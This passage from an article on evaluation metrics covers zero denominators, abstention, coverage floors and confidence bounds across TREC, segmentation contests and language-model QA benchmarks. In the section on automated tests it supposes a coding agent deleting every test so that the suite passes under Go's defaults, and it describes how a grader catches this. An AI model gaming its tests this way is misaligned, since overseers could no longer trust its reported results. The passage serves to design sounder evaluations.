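In 2016 TREC published scores under both rules and kept the official rule as primary. It also removed delay from the score and reported it separately. In the results reported in Lin, Roegiest and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track*, a run's official score equals its score under the alternative plus the credit it earned by staying silent on silent days. The empty run's official score was 0.2339, all of it from silent days.

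| Run in 2016 | Notifications sent | Score with credit for silence | Rank of 41 | Score without it | Credit for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMP2016 run3-13 | 443 | 0.2698 | 1 | 0.0483 | 0.2215 |
| nudt_sna-28 | 39 | 0.2344 | 14 | 0.0004 | 0.2340 |
| Empty run | 0 | 0.2339 | – | 0 | 0.2339 |
| UDInfoSPP-48 | 2,236 | 0.0915 | 36 | 0.0594 | 0.0321 |

More than four fifths of the winning run's score came from sending nothing. The run in 14th place sent 39 notifications in ten days, hardly any of them useful, yet it beat 27 other runs. UDInfoSPP-48 would have ranked first without credit for silence, but it ranked 36th because it sent something on most silent days. Of the 41 runs, 16 beat the empty run.

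For 2017, the organisers dropped the alternative rule. According to Lin, Mohammed and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2017 Real-Time Summarization Track*, later research had judged it flawed because sending more tweets never lowered the score on a silent day, so the metric tracked the number of tweets more than their quality. Under the new primary score, a silent day's score fell gradually instead of jumping from one to zero. A system scored one minus the share of its ten-tweet quota that it used, so one tweet gave 0.9 and ten gave 0.

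The empty run now scored 0.1765, and 38 of 41 runs beat it. The new rule explains only part of this, because 32 of the runs also beat the empty run under the old rule.

The slope also greatly reduces the penalty for speculative tweets. Suppose a system cannot tell which days are silent and is deciding whether to send its single best tweet. If 17.65% of days are silent, sending the tweet raises the system's expected score under the old rule only if the expected gain on the other days is above 0.1765/0.8235, or about 0.21. Under the new rule, the penalty for a tweet on a silent day is a tenth as large, so the expected gain only has to exceed about 0.021. The run with the highest score under the new rule, HLJIT's testRun2, would have come 11th under the old one. Its scores are consistent with sending about one tweet on nearly every silent day.

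TREC also had people judge the tweets on their phones during the test. The share of tweets they judged relevant and novel correlated more strongly with the old score (R² = 0.615) than with the new one (R² = 0.384), where 1 is a perfect linear fit. This is limited evidence for the old rule, because the judges saw only the tweets that systems sent and could not credit a system for silence.

An empty run also beat every submitted run on a TREC score that is not a ratio. This score subtracts a penalty for irrelevant tweets from the total gain, and TREC reported it with three different weights. The empty run scored 0, and every submitted run in 2016 and 2017 scored below 0 at all three weights.

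### Blank images

In image segmentation, a system marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tumour. The set of marked pixels is called a mask. The usual score is the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in the system's mask + pixels in the reference mask).

Dice is F1 applied to pixels, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out. If a scan shows no tumour and the system marks nothing, Dice is 0/0.

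In 2019, Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, ran a contest on finding pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The contest averaged Dice scores over the images and gave an image a 1 when the predicted and true masks were both empty, so a blank submission's score equalled the share of X-rays without pneumothorax. That share was about 78% in the training images, so a blank submission would score about 0.78 on a test set with the same mix.

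Real models did not score much higher. In *SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax Segmentation*, a forum thread, one entrant reported 0.7976 for a very basic first attempt and about 0.78 for everything tried afterwards, including larger models and longer training. Scores at that level are almost no evidence of whether a model can outline a pneumothorax. *Chest X-ray pneumothorax segmentation using U-Net with EfficientNet and ResNet architectures* reports a mean Dice of 0.8608, which placed its system in the top one percent. With 78% healthy images, a system that left every healthy image blank could reach that average with a mean Dice of only 0.37 on the images that showed a pneumothorax.

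A hypothetical test with 1,000 X-rays, 780 of them healthy, shows what each convention rewards. One model has a mean Dice of 0.70 on the 220 unhealthy images but wrongly marks something on 156 of the healthy ones. A second model has the same mean Dice on the unhealthy images and marks nothing on the healthy ones.

| Convention | Blank submission | Model with false alarms | Model without false alarms |
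|---|---|---|---|
| Both masks empty scores 1 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.934 |
| Both masks empty scores 0 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Skip the image if both masks are empty | 0 | 0.410 | 0.700 |
| Score only the 220 images with pneumothorax | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Under the first rule, the blank submission beats a model that finds and outlines the disease reasonably well. The second rule prevents this but doesn't penalize false alarms on healthy images. Kaggle used the second rule in a later contest on scans of the stomach and intestines, according to the contest rules copied in *Gastrointestinal tract Image-Segmentation*, although that contest also had a distance-based metric that could penalize stray marks.

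The third rule gives a blank submission no credit and still penalizes false alarms, because a mark on a healthy image adds a zero to the average. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) uses this rule for Dice. The rule's weakness is that systems can have different denominators, here 376 images for the model with false alarms and 220 for the one without.

*Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) argues for the fourth rule on the grounds that detecting an object is a different task from outlining it, and that Dice suits only outlining. It states that no known published work includes images with empty reference masks, but the pneumothorax result of 0.8608 appears to be a counterexample. The fourth rule works only alongside a separate detection score. In the example, the model with false alarms correctly leaves 80% of the healthy images blank, which its score of 0.700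 does not show.

*Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) cites *Metrics reloaded*, a set of recommendations from a consortium of 73 experts, for the most mathematically consistent rule, under which overlap scores are 100% if both masks are empty and 0% if only one is. This rule still favours blank submissions. *Metrics reloaded* gives more useful advice earlier in its procedure, where evaluators first decide whether their problem is classifying images, detecting objects or outlining them, and then choose several complementary metrics. *USE-Evaluator* (2022) builds the choice of problem type into the scoring. If the object is smaller than a volume that matters clinically, it scores the image as a yes-or-no classification instead of comparing outlines.

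*MeshMetrics* (2025) found that software tools from Google DeepMind and the *Metrics reloaded* group treat empty masks differently, and that the treatment varies between metrics within the same tool. When both masks are empty, its own software gives the best possible value but flags the case so that evaluators can analyse it separately.

Pooling avoids most of these choices. In *Dice for empty images?*, a thread on the forum of DrivenData, another contest site, dmitryakonovalov asked how a contest on mapping kelp would score images without any. The answer was that the contest calculated Dice once, over all pixels in the test set. False alarms on empty images then lower the score, and a blank submission gets 0. But correct blanks earn no explicit credit, and an image with a huge kelp forest outweighs dozens with small patches. *Metrics reloaded* recommends scoring each image first, because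 pixels from the same image are not independent. Pooling also fails if the whole test set is empty, which makes the scoring code in *Evaluation Metric clarification for empty masks case* stop with an error.

Another reply to dmitryakonovalov suggested adding a small number, ε, to both the numerator and the denominator. This turns 0/0 into ε/ε = 1, the same result as the first rule. Chen and colleagues' factuality reward, F/(T + 1), adds to the denominator only, which turns 0/0 into 0/1 = 0. Other additions give values in between. For example, a standard smoothing formula for proportions, (TP + 1)/(TP + FP + 2), gives System C 50%, System B 67% and System A 70%. The order is sensible, but C's 50% comes entirely from the formula.

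### The false discovery rate

Statisticians who test thousands of hypotheses at once, for example to find which genes are linked to a disease, chose the convention that favours silence, and they had a good reason. Let R be the number of hypotheses that a procedure rejects, each of which counts as a discovery, and V the number of those discoveries that are false. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg defined the false discovery rate as

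FDR = the expected value of V / max(R, 1).

Dividing by the larger of R and 1 makes the ratio 0/1 = 0 when the procedure rejects nothing, so making no discoveries counts as making no error. Since V/R is one minus precision, this is the same as giving a precision of one to a system that flags nothing.

The convention is needed for the case where no gene has any effect. Every discovery is then false, so V/R is 1 whenever R is above zero. If statisticians left out studies with no discoveries, the rate would be 100% for every procedure, however cautious, and none could guarantee a rate below 5%. Counting those studies as zero makes the rate equal to the chance of making any discovery, which a procedure can keep low.

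John Storey proposed the alternative in 2002. His positive false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R given that R is above zero, so it skips the empty cases. The two are linked by

FDR = positive FDR × probability of at least one discovery.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 studies of effects that don't exist and announces discoveries in five of them. Its FDR is 5%, but its positive FDR is 100%, because every discovery it announced is false. Someone who reads one of the five announcements needs the positive FDR, since the FDR also covers the 95 studies that nobody hears about. The two rates are nearly equal when a procedure is almost certain to produce at least one discovery, as in large genetic studies.

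The convention does little harm in statistics because researchers use the FDR as a limit, not a score to optimise. They fix it at, say, 5% and look for the procedure that makes the most true discoveries within that limit. A procedure that rejects nothing makes no discoveries, so it comes last, although it would come first on a leaderboard that ranked procedures by FDR alone.

### Claims that are true because nothing was said

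A statement about every member of an empty set is vacuously true, because no member can contradict it. "Every claim in this answer is correct" is therefore true of an answer with no claims, just as an agent that takes no action breaks no rules. Python's `all()` function likewise returns `True` for an empty list. The share of correct claims in an empty answer is 0/0, which is undefined, but checking whether every claim is correct returns true, so an evaluator may never notice that there was a convention to choose.

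Conformal factuality, a method Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto published in 2024, gives a guarantee of this form. It splits a language model's answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the developer takes answers whose claims people have already checked and finds, for each answer, the lowest cutoff that leaves no false claims. If an answer has a true claim at 0.9, a false one at 0.7 and a true one at 0.5, the cutoff must be just above 0.7, which also deletes the true claim at 0.5. If the claim with the highest score is false, the cutoff must be high enough to delete every claim.

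With 99 checked answers and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the 99 cutoffs and takes the 90th lowest. If new questions come from the same population as the checked ones, the filtered answer to a new question has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model or its confidence scores, but poor scores raise the cutoff, so the filter removes more true claims.

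Empty answers count towards the 90%. Suppose the filter empties 40 of 100 answers and 10 of the other 60 still contain an error. The method meets its guarantee, since 90 answers contain no false claim, but only 50 of the 60 non-empty answers, or 83%, are free of errors. The FDR and Storey's version differ in the same way. Mohri and Hashimoto reported how much text their method kept as well as how often the output was correct. At guarantees of 80% to 90%, it kept most of the original output.

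John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed the deletions later in 2024. Their method can weaken the guarantee for a question where the usual level would delete too much. A user might get most of an answer with a 70% chance that all of it is correct, instead of a blank with a 90% guarantee. They also trained the confidence scores to keep more claims at a given level. Because the guarantee level varies between answers, users have to read it along with each answer.

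Automated tests have the same gap. A test suite usually passes if no test fails, which is true of a suite with no tests. The Python tool pytest exits with an error code if it finds no tests. The JavaScript tool Jest reports a failure unless the developer switches on an option that lets an empty suite pass. Go's standard test command notes that a package has no test files and finishes successfully. A coding agent that deleted every test would therefore fail under the default settings of pytest and Jest but pass under Go's.

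Raising an error when a test suite is empty doesn't stop an agent from deleting 49 of 50 tests. A grader can catch both partial and complete deletion by keeping a list of the 50 test names and counting any missing test as failed. The suite then passes only if all 50 listed tests pass, so an empty suite fails.

### Choosing a convention

The choice depends on what the score is for and on who can empty the denominator.

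| Purpose | Convention for 0/0 |
|---|---|
| Rank systems by precision when there is something to find | Zero |
| Average recall over classes or images, some with nothing to find | Skip those with nothing to find, for every system |
| Reward a system for staying silent when it should | One for correct silence, zero for a false alarm or a missed case |
| Tell users how far to trust the output they receive | Undefined, with the number of empty outputs beside it |
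| Set a limit on errors | One, if another measure rewards output |
| Measure total performance when many groups are small | Pool the counts |

Zero is the safest default for precision because no system can gain by returning nothing. But when there was nothing to find, returning nothing is correct and a zero is unjustified, so the evaluator has to check for such cases before applying the default.

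Skipping undefined scores is safe if the test set alone determines which scores are undefined. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends skipping sensitivity (recall) on images without objects, since precision already penalizes false alarms there. Skipping undefined precision is much riskier in a ranking, because a system can get a class skipped by never predicting it.

Crediting correct silence is reasonable when false alarms do real harm, as with notifications, but most of the score can then come from cases that need no skill. TREC published the empty run's score next to the others, so readers could see that 0.25 was close to worthless. Separate averages for the cases with and without something to find would have been more informative. The 2016 winner scored about 0.95 on silent days and 0.06 on the rest, while UDInfoSPP-48 scored about 0.14 and 0.08.

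## Minimum coverage, minimum counts and reporting coverage

System B flagged a single change in the bug-finding test and scored 1/1, so a convention for 0/0 doesn't affect it. Evaluators have two rules for denominators that are small but not zero. A minimum count, such as 50 answers, makes a high score by luck less likely. Minimum coverage, such as answers to 60% of the items, limits how much a system can gain by answering only the easy ones.

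Minimum coverage and minimum counts can't replace each other. On a test with a million items, a system that gives 50 answers meets the minimum count but skips 99.995% of the test. Three answers meet the minimum coverage on a test with five items, but if the questions are yes-or-no, a system that guesses has a one in eight chance of getting all three right.

### Confidence bounds

Instead of fixing a minimum count, an evaluator can rank systems by the lower end of a confidence interval, which drops when the count is small. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives Wilson's formula. If a system is right in a share p of n cases, the lower end of the 95% interval is

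[p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Score | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right of 1 | 100% | 20.7% |
| 84 right of 120 | 70% | 61.3% |
| 35 right of 35 | 100% | 90.1% |

For a perfect score, the formula reduces to n/(n + 3.84). The bound correctly ranks System B, with its single flag, far below System A, with 84 correct flags out of 120. But System B would overtake A with only seven flags if all were correct, because its bound would then be 64.6%.

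A confidence bound also cannot stop a system from picking its cases. Suppose a system made 35 correct flags out of 35, all on the most obvious of the 100 faults. The bound is a fair estimate of how often its future flags on equally obvious faults will be right, but it does not account for the 65 faults that the system did not flag. More data of the same kind would raise the bound further, to 98.9% for 350 correct flags out of 350.

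The choice of interval matters most when the count is tiny. The common textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives System B an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks. NIST also describes an exact binomial method, which gives a lower bound of 90.0% for 35 out of 35, almost the same as Wilson's, but only 2.5% for 1 out of 1. Because the result depends heavily on the formula when counts are very small, an evaluator who ranks by the lower bound still has a reason to set a minimum count.

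### Luck across many comparisons

A minimum count that is high enough for one system may be too low for a leaderboard. Suppose 50 systems each have a true accuracy of 70%, and each answers ten questions. Each system has a 2.8% chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the 50 does. If every system has to answer 30 questions, the chance that any of them gets a perfect score falls to about 0.1%. Trying 50 thresholds on one system also makes a perfect score by luck more likely, though usually by less, because the answers above one threshold overlap with those above the next.

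Confidence bounds need a similar adjustment. The lower bound of a 95% interval is too high about 2.5% of the time. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one lower bound is too high is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of comparisons, here 20. This raises z from 1.96 to 3.02 and reduces the three lower bounds in the table to 9.9%, 56.3% and 79.3%. A developer who compares thresholds can more simply choose the threshold on one set of items and report the score on another.

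### Error at each level of coverage

If a system gives a confidence score with each answer, its coverage depends on the confidence threshold its user sets. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such a system by its risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on answered items against coverage.

Ortiz (2026) measured one for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and stated its confidence in each answer. The system withheld answers with confidence below a threshold. The counts of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

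| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 70 | 23.6% |
| 0.625 | 263 | 87.7% | 47 | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 18 | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1 | 1.9% |

Ortiz applied a minimum count to the curve, leaving out of his analysis and figures any error rate based on fewer than 50 accepted answers, which he holds "should not be interpreted". The last row, with 52, only just qualifies. A sample of that size can rule out a terrible system but is too small to separate two good ones. By Wilson's formula, one error in 52 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 10.1%, a range that includes the 9.4% in the row above.

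He then repeated the test with six frames per video instead of 15 to 18. At the threshold of 0.71, the error rate was 9.3%, almost the same as before, but coverage had dropped to 53.7%. The error rate alone would not have shown this drop.

Evaluators can get a single number from the curve by reporting either accuracy at a fixed coverage or coverage at a fixed accuracy. The first suits a team that knows how many cases it can hand to people, and the second suits a team that knows how many errors it can tolerate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports the second as "coverage at target risk".

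Either number can mislead if two systems' curves cross, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Sharp's error rate | Steady's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 12% |
| 100% | 30% | 18% |

Sharp is less accurate overall but better at detecting its own mistakes. To favour their own systems, Sharp's developer can report error at 50% coverage and Steady's developer can report it at 80%. Both figures would be correct. A 6% limit on the error rate favours Sharp, which can answer 50% of the questions within that limit, while a 12% limit favours Steady, which can answer 80%. If one system's error is lower at every coverage level, the choice of coverage level or error limit cannot change which system ranks higher. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that for two models of equal accuracy, this happens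 exactly when the same model also has the higher ROC curve everywhere. The ROC curve is a standard plot of how well a score separates two groups, here right and wrong answers.

The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so no single level has to be chosen. But the error rates at low coverage have small denominators. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer is its most confident one, its error rates as coverage grows are 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and their mean is 0.29. If the wrong answer is its least confident one, the mean is 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this gives confident errors too much weight. They divide the errors by all items instead of only the answered ones, which changes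 the two means to 0.10 and 0.01. On five of their six datasets, this substantially altered the ranking of the methods they compared.

At zero coverage the error rate is 0/0, so software that calculates the area also needs a convention for a zero denominator. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found an implementation that set the error rate to zero below the lowest coverage a method could reach. If a method gives its top confidence score to 40% of the items, no threshold can make it answer fewer than that, so this implementation gave it an error rate of zero below 40% coverage. The paper's own code instead extends the last measured error rate down to zero coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts its curve at a single answer, so it never reaches 0/0.

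Many chatbot tests record no confidence scores, so they yield only one point per model, and joint reporting means giving coverage alongside accuracy. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for AISI's Inspect, reports both. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano attempted 42.2% of the questions, with an accuracy of 25.6% on those it attempted and 10.8% overall. Readers can see that the model skipped more than half of the test, but not how it would have done if it had skipped fewer questions.

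### A guaranteed limit on errors

A developer who picks the lowest confidence threshold with an error rate under 2% may have picked it partly because the sample happened to contain few errors above it, so the true error rate may be above 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, corrects for this. It takes a trained classifier that scores its own confidence, a set of labelled examples, a limit on the error rate, and a small permitted probability that the true error rate exceeds that limit. It then searches for the widest coverage that meets the limit.

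1. Sort the examples by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n answers above the threshold and the e errors among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which the chance of seeing e or fewer errors in n answers would be only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This b is an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If b is below r, lower the threshold to cover more. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the remaining range each time, for k rounds.

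Dividing δ by k is the Bonferroni correction for testing k thresholds. The chance that any of the k bounds is too low is then at most δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with about 25,000 examples and δ = 0.001. They set an error limit of 2% and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses. On separate test images, their better network answered 59.4% of the time with an error rate of 1.9%. When only the first guess counted, coverage was 25.9% at the same limit.

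The guarantee implies a minimum count. With 25,000 examples, k is 15, so each bound may fail with a probability of 0.001/15. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 476 accepted examples before its bound falls below 2%, so System B's single flag could never pass. The guarantee sets no minimum coverage, however, and 476 examples are less than 2% of the 25,000. The method searches for wide coverage, but if the confidence scores are poor, it may find very little, or return a bound well above the limit. Users therefore need to see the bound and the coverage along with the promised limit.

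Later work adapts the approach to new settings. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses the 2017 algorithm to choose its thresholds. *SAFER* (2025) applies the same kind of exact bound to language models that draw several candidate answers to a question. It looks for the number of candidates needed to keep the risk of missing an acceptable answer under a limit, and abstains if even the largest permitted number is too few.

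All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled examples. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested the effect of changing the mix of easy and hard questions. With a single threshold meant to keep errors under 10%, errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper instead proposes a separate threshold for each group of questions, with δ divided among the groups. On a set of school science questions with an unchanged mix, this reduced violations for the small model Qwen3-4B from 11% of trials to none in 500, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8%. On a harder test, the same model stayed within the limit only because it answered no questions.

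The 11% is itself above the 5% that the single threshold was supposed to guarantee. The paper attributes this to a small sample of labelled examples. The method also picks the loosest of 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them, which may have contributed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method would divide it.

### Forcing every answer

An evaluator can also require 100% coverage, so that a system cannot choose which questions to answer. Epoch AI comes close to this on a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA that Google cleaned up. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, since August 2026 it has ended each question by telling the system that this is a guessing game, that "There's no penalty for being wrong", and that it should give a single best guess.

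Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so Haiku's overall accuracy could not exceed 18%, however much it knew. Epoch tried nine wordings on 12 models before choosing one. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch reports the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Because models answer nearly every question, this share is almost the same as accuracy on answered questions, and it measures how much a model can recall when it is free to guess. It compares knowledge more fairly than the old scores, which also depended on willingness to answer. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses, especially on the 41% of questions that ask for a date or a number.

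The score does not show what a model does when it is unsure and has not been told to guess. If two models each get 40% right under this prompt, one might decline most of the questions it would get wrong in ordinary use, while the other might give a false answer to every one. Epoch says on its page that admitting ignorance is more desirable than a wrong answer, but the score gives both zero, and Epoch has retired the scores it measured without the prompt.

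Publishing an ordinary run next to the forced one, as Zhong and colleagues did for five models on RevisitQA, would show both what a model knows and how cautious it is. Suppose a model normally gets 150 of 1,000 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 820. When forced to answer, it gets 280 right. If its answers to the 180 questions it answered before do not change, we can work out from the totals alone that it got 130 of the 820 declined questions right, or 16%. Its refusals were mostly sensible, although it missed nearly half of the right answers it could have given.

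### Ways around a coverage floor

A coverage floor below 100% still lets a system choose some questions to skip, and a developer can meet the floor without making the system more useful, for example by having it guess. Careful, the hypothetical system from the section on abstention, answered 600 of 1,000 questions and got 510 right. If it is the same model as Full, it would have got 90 of the other 400 right. A floor of 80% requires it to answer 200 more. If these are chosen at random and it answers them as well as it can, the expected gain is 45 right answers, and its accuracy on answered questions drops from 85% to 69%. If it answers them with made-up names instead, accuracy drops to 64%.

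Guessing therefore gets a system onto the leaderboard but lowers its score. If the developer ships the version that passed the test, users also get at least 155 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The evaluator can avoid this by asking for an answer and a confidence score on every item, and then applying the confidence cutoff itself. A system can give its guesses low confidence scores, and the version that users see can still withhold them. Overstating confidence in a guess would not help, because it would rank the guess above sounder answers and raise the error rate at low coverage.

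A system can also meet the coverage floor by putting disclaimers in front of its guesses. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, calls this partial abstention. If the evaluator counts these responses towards coverage but leaves them out of the accuracy calculation, the system can meet the floor without wrong guesses lowering its accuracy. Each response therefore has to be treated as either an answer or an abstention in both calculations.

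A system can also meet the floor by answering easy topics and leaving out a hard group. In the earlier example with routine and specialist questions, Careful reached 60% coverage overall but answered only 24% of the specialist questions. Separate floors for each group would catch this, but each group needs enough items, and the number required grows with the number of groups. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs at least 29 answers, all of them correct. With five groups and a Bonferroni correction, the minimum rises to 44. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* admits groups with as few as 30 labelled examples, so with five groups, the smallest could never qualify for their own threshold.

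The evaluator should also define the groups without using the tested system's output. That paper sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own confidence, so changing the model would move questions between groups. The paper acknowledges this problem and reports that the single threshold still failed when the test of a changed mix was repeated with difficulty ratings from another model.

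Nobody can list every hard group in advance, so the evaluator can also require answers to a random sample of the items that a system skipped. If Careful had to answer 100 of its 400 skipped questions and got 22 right, the evaluator could estimate that it would get about 88 of the 400 right. The sample has to be random, and the developer must not know beforehand which items it will contain.

Even without evasion, systems will tend to answer only as many cases as the coverage floor requires. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses a classifier that minimises its error rate subject to a coverage floor. The best strategy is to answer the cases with the lowest expected error until coverage reaches the floor, and to reject the rest. If the floor is 60% and the ranking uses accuracy on answered items, a system that could handle 90% of cases well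 will therefore answer only 60%.

If the evaluator instead fixes an error limit and ranks systems by coverage, a developer who could keep errors at 2% will accept 5% to gain coverage if the limit allows it. That may be what the evaluator wants, provided that 5% is tolerable. Otherwise, reporting accuracy at several coverage levels gives developers less reason to tune a system to one of them.

### Setting the floor from the cost of an unanswered case

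Franc and colleagues also proved that a coverage floor, an error limit and an explicit penalty for abstaining all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer the least risky cases up to some cutoff. Only the cutoff differs. Choosing a coverage floor therefore implicitly sets a penalty for leaving a case unanswered.

When costs are explicit, a system should answer if the expected cost of being wrong is below the cost of not answering. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a human check costs $25, the system should answer whenever its chance of error is below 25%. In Ortiz's results, the 52 most confident answers contained one error, the next 139 contained 17 (12%), the next 72 contained 29 (40%), and the last 33 contained 23 (70%). At $25 per unanswered case, the system should answer only the first two groups. The table gives the total cost for all 300 questions, with wrong answers at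 $100 each.

| Coverage | Unanswered case costs $10 | $25 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | **$2,580** | $6,300 | $12,500 |
| 63.7% | $2,890 | **$4,525** | $7,250 |
| 87.7% | $5,070 | $5,625 | **$6,550** |
| 98.7% | $7,040 | $7,100 | $7,200 |

The coverage with the lowest cost, in bold, rises from 17% to 88% as the cost of an unanswered case rises from $10 to $50. No minimum coverage suits every use, so an evaluator who sets one should state the costs used to choose it. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) similarly uses the utility of a correct abstention to derive a rule for when a language model answers or abstains.

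It is often hard to quantify how bad an error or an abstention is. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where few people could put a sensible number on either a handover or a mistake. Minimum coverage can instead be based on staffing. If a clinic receives 1,000 scans a day and its doctors can read 400, the system has to handle at least the other 600, or 60%.

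A fixed coverage floor can penalize honest systems if some items have no right answer. In RevisitQA, the correct response to 26% of the questions is to abstain. A floor of 80% would force even a perfect system to give false answers to at least 6% of the questions. The floor should therefore apply only to items that the evaluator has marked as answerable. A system should not be able to remove an item just by claiming that it is unanswerable.

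Poor input is another good reason for a system to miss a coverage minimum. With six frames per video, Ortiz's system fell short of 60% coverage at its usual threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.625 would have raised coverage to 78.7%, but 28 of the 75 extra answers would have been wrong. At $100 for a wrong answer and $25 for an unanswered one, the extra answers would have cost $2,800, while leaving those questions to people would have cost $1,875.

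It may also be impossible to meet both a coverage floor and an error limit. None of the thresholds that Ortiz reports gives both 60% coverage and an error rate under 5%. Methods that choose among a model's sampled answers have a related problem, according to *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026). If every sample is wrong, no method can choose a right one, so some error limits cannot be met. A system that reports that it cannot meet the error limit is more useful than one that meets the coverage floor by guessing.

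A system can also fall below the floor by chance. A system with a true coverage of 62% will miss a 60% floor about 30% of the time on a test of 100 items. For these reasons, an evaluator should keep a system that misses the floor in the results table, marked as below the floor, with its coverage and accuracy. If it were left out, readers couldn't distinguish it from a system that nobody tested.

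## Scores that count unanswered items

Overall accuracy counts every question, but it gives an unanswered question the same zero as a wrong answer, so a system gains nothing by admitting ignorance. Several other scores also count every question but score errors and abstentions differently from each other.

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers, n the number of unanswered questions, and N the total number of questions. The table shows eight scores for Full, Careful, Near-silent and Silent, the four hypothetical systems from the section on abstention.

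| Score | Formula | Full | Careful | Near-silent | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | c/N | 60% | 51% | 1% | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2c/(2c + 2i + n) | 60% | 63.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Penalty of 1 | (c − i)/N | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Penalty of 9 | (c − 9i)/N | −3.00 | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c@1 | (c + n × c/N)/N | 60% | 71.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Generalised risk (lower is better) | i/N | 40% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
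| Fixed credit of 25% | (c + 0.25n)/N | 60% | 61% | 25.8% | 25% |
| Accuracy factor | c/N × (1 − (i/(c + i))⁴) | 58.5% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The answers are the same in every row, yet Full, Careful and Near-silent each come first on at least one score, and Silent ties for first on generalised risk.

### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues wanted one number that reflects both overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions, so they took the harmonic mean of the two:

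F = 2 / [(c + i + n)/c + (c + i)/c] = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so Near-silent scores below 2% despite perfect accuracy on its ten answers. The formula penalizes an unanswered question half as much as a wrong answer, because an unanswered question adds one to the denominator and a wrong answer adds two.

Very different systems can get the same F-score. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that attempts every question and gets 30% right scores 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts gets about the same score with only 19% of all questions right. It would get about 5% of all questions wrong, compared with 70% for the first model.

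Later benchmarks have adopted the F-score, including *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025). *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) adopts it too but calls it "accuracy". By that measure, Careful would have an "accuracy" of 63.8%, although it gets 51% of all questions right and 85% of those it answers.

The F-score penalizes silence, but it also rewards guessing, a problem that Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with pointing out. Suppose a system is deciding whether to answer one more question, which it has a chance q of getting right, and let n count only the other unanswered questions. If it abstains, its score is 2c/(2c + 2i + n + 1). If it answers, the denominator becomes 2c + 2i + n + 2 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the expected numerator is 2c + 2q. Answering therefore pays if

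(2c + 2q)/(2c + 2i + n + 2) > 2c/(2c + 2i + n + 1),

which simplifies to

q > c/(2c + 2i + n + 1).

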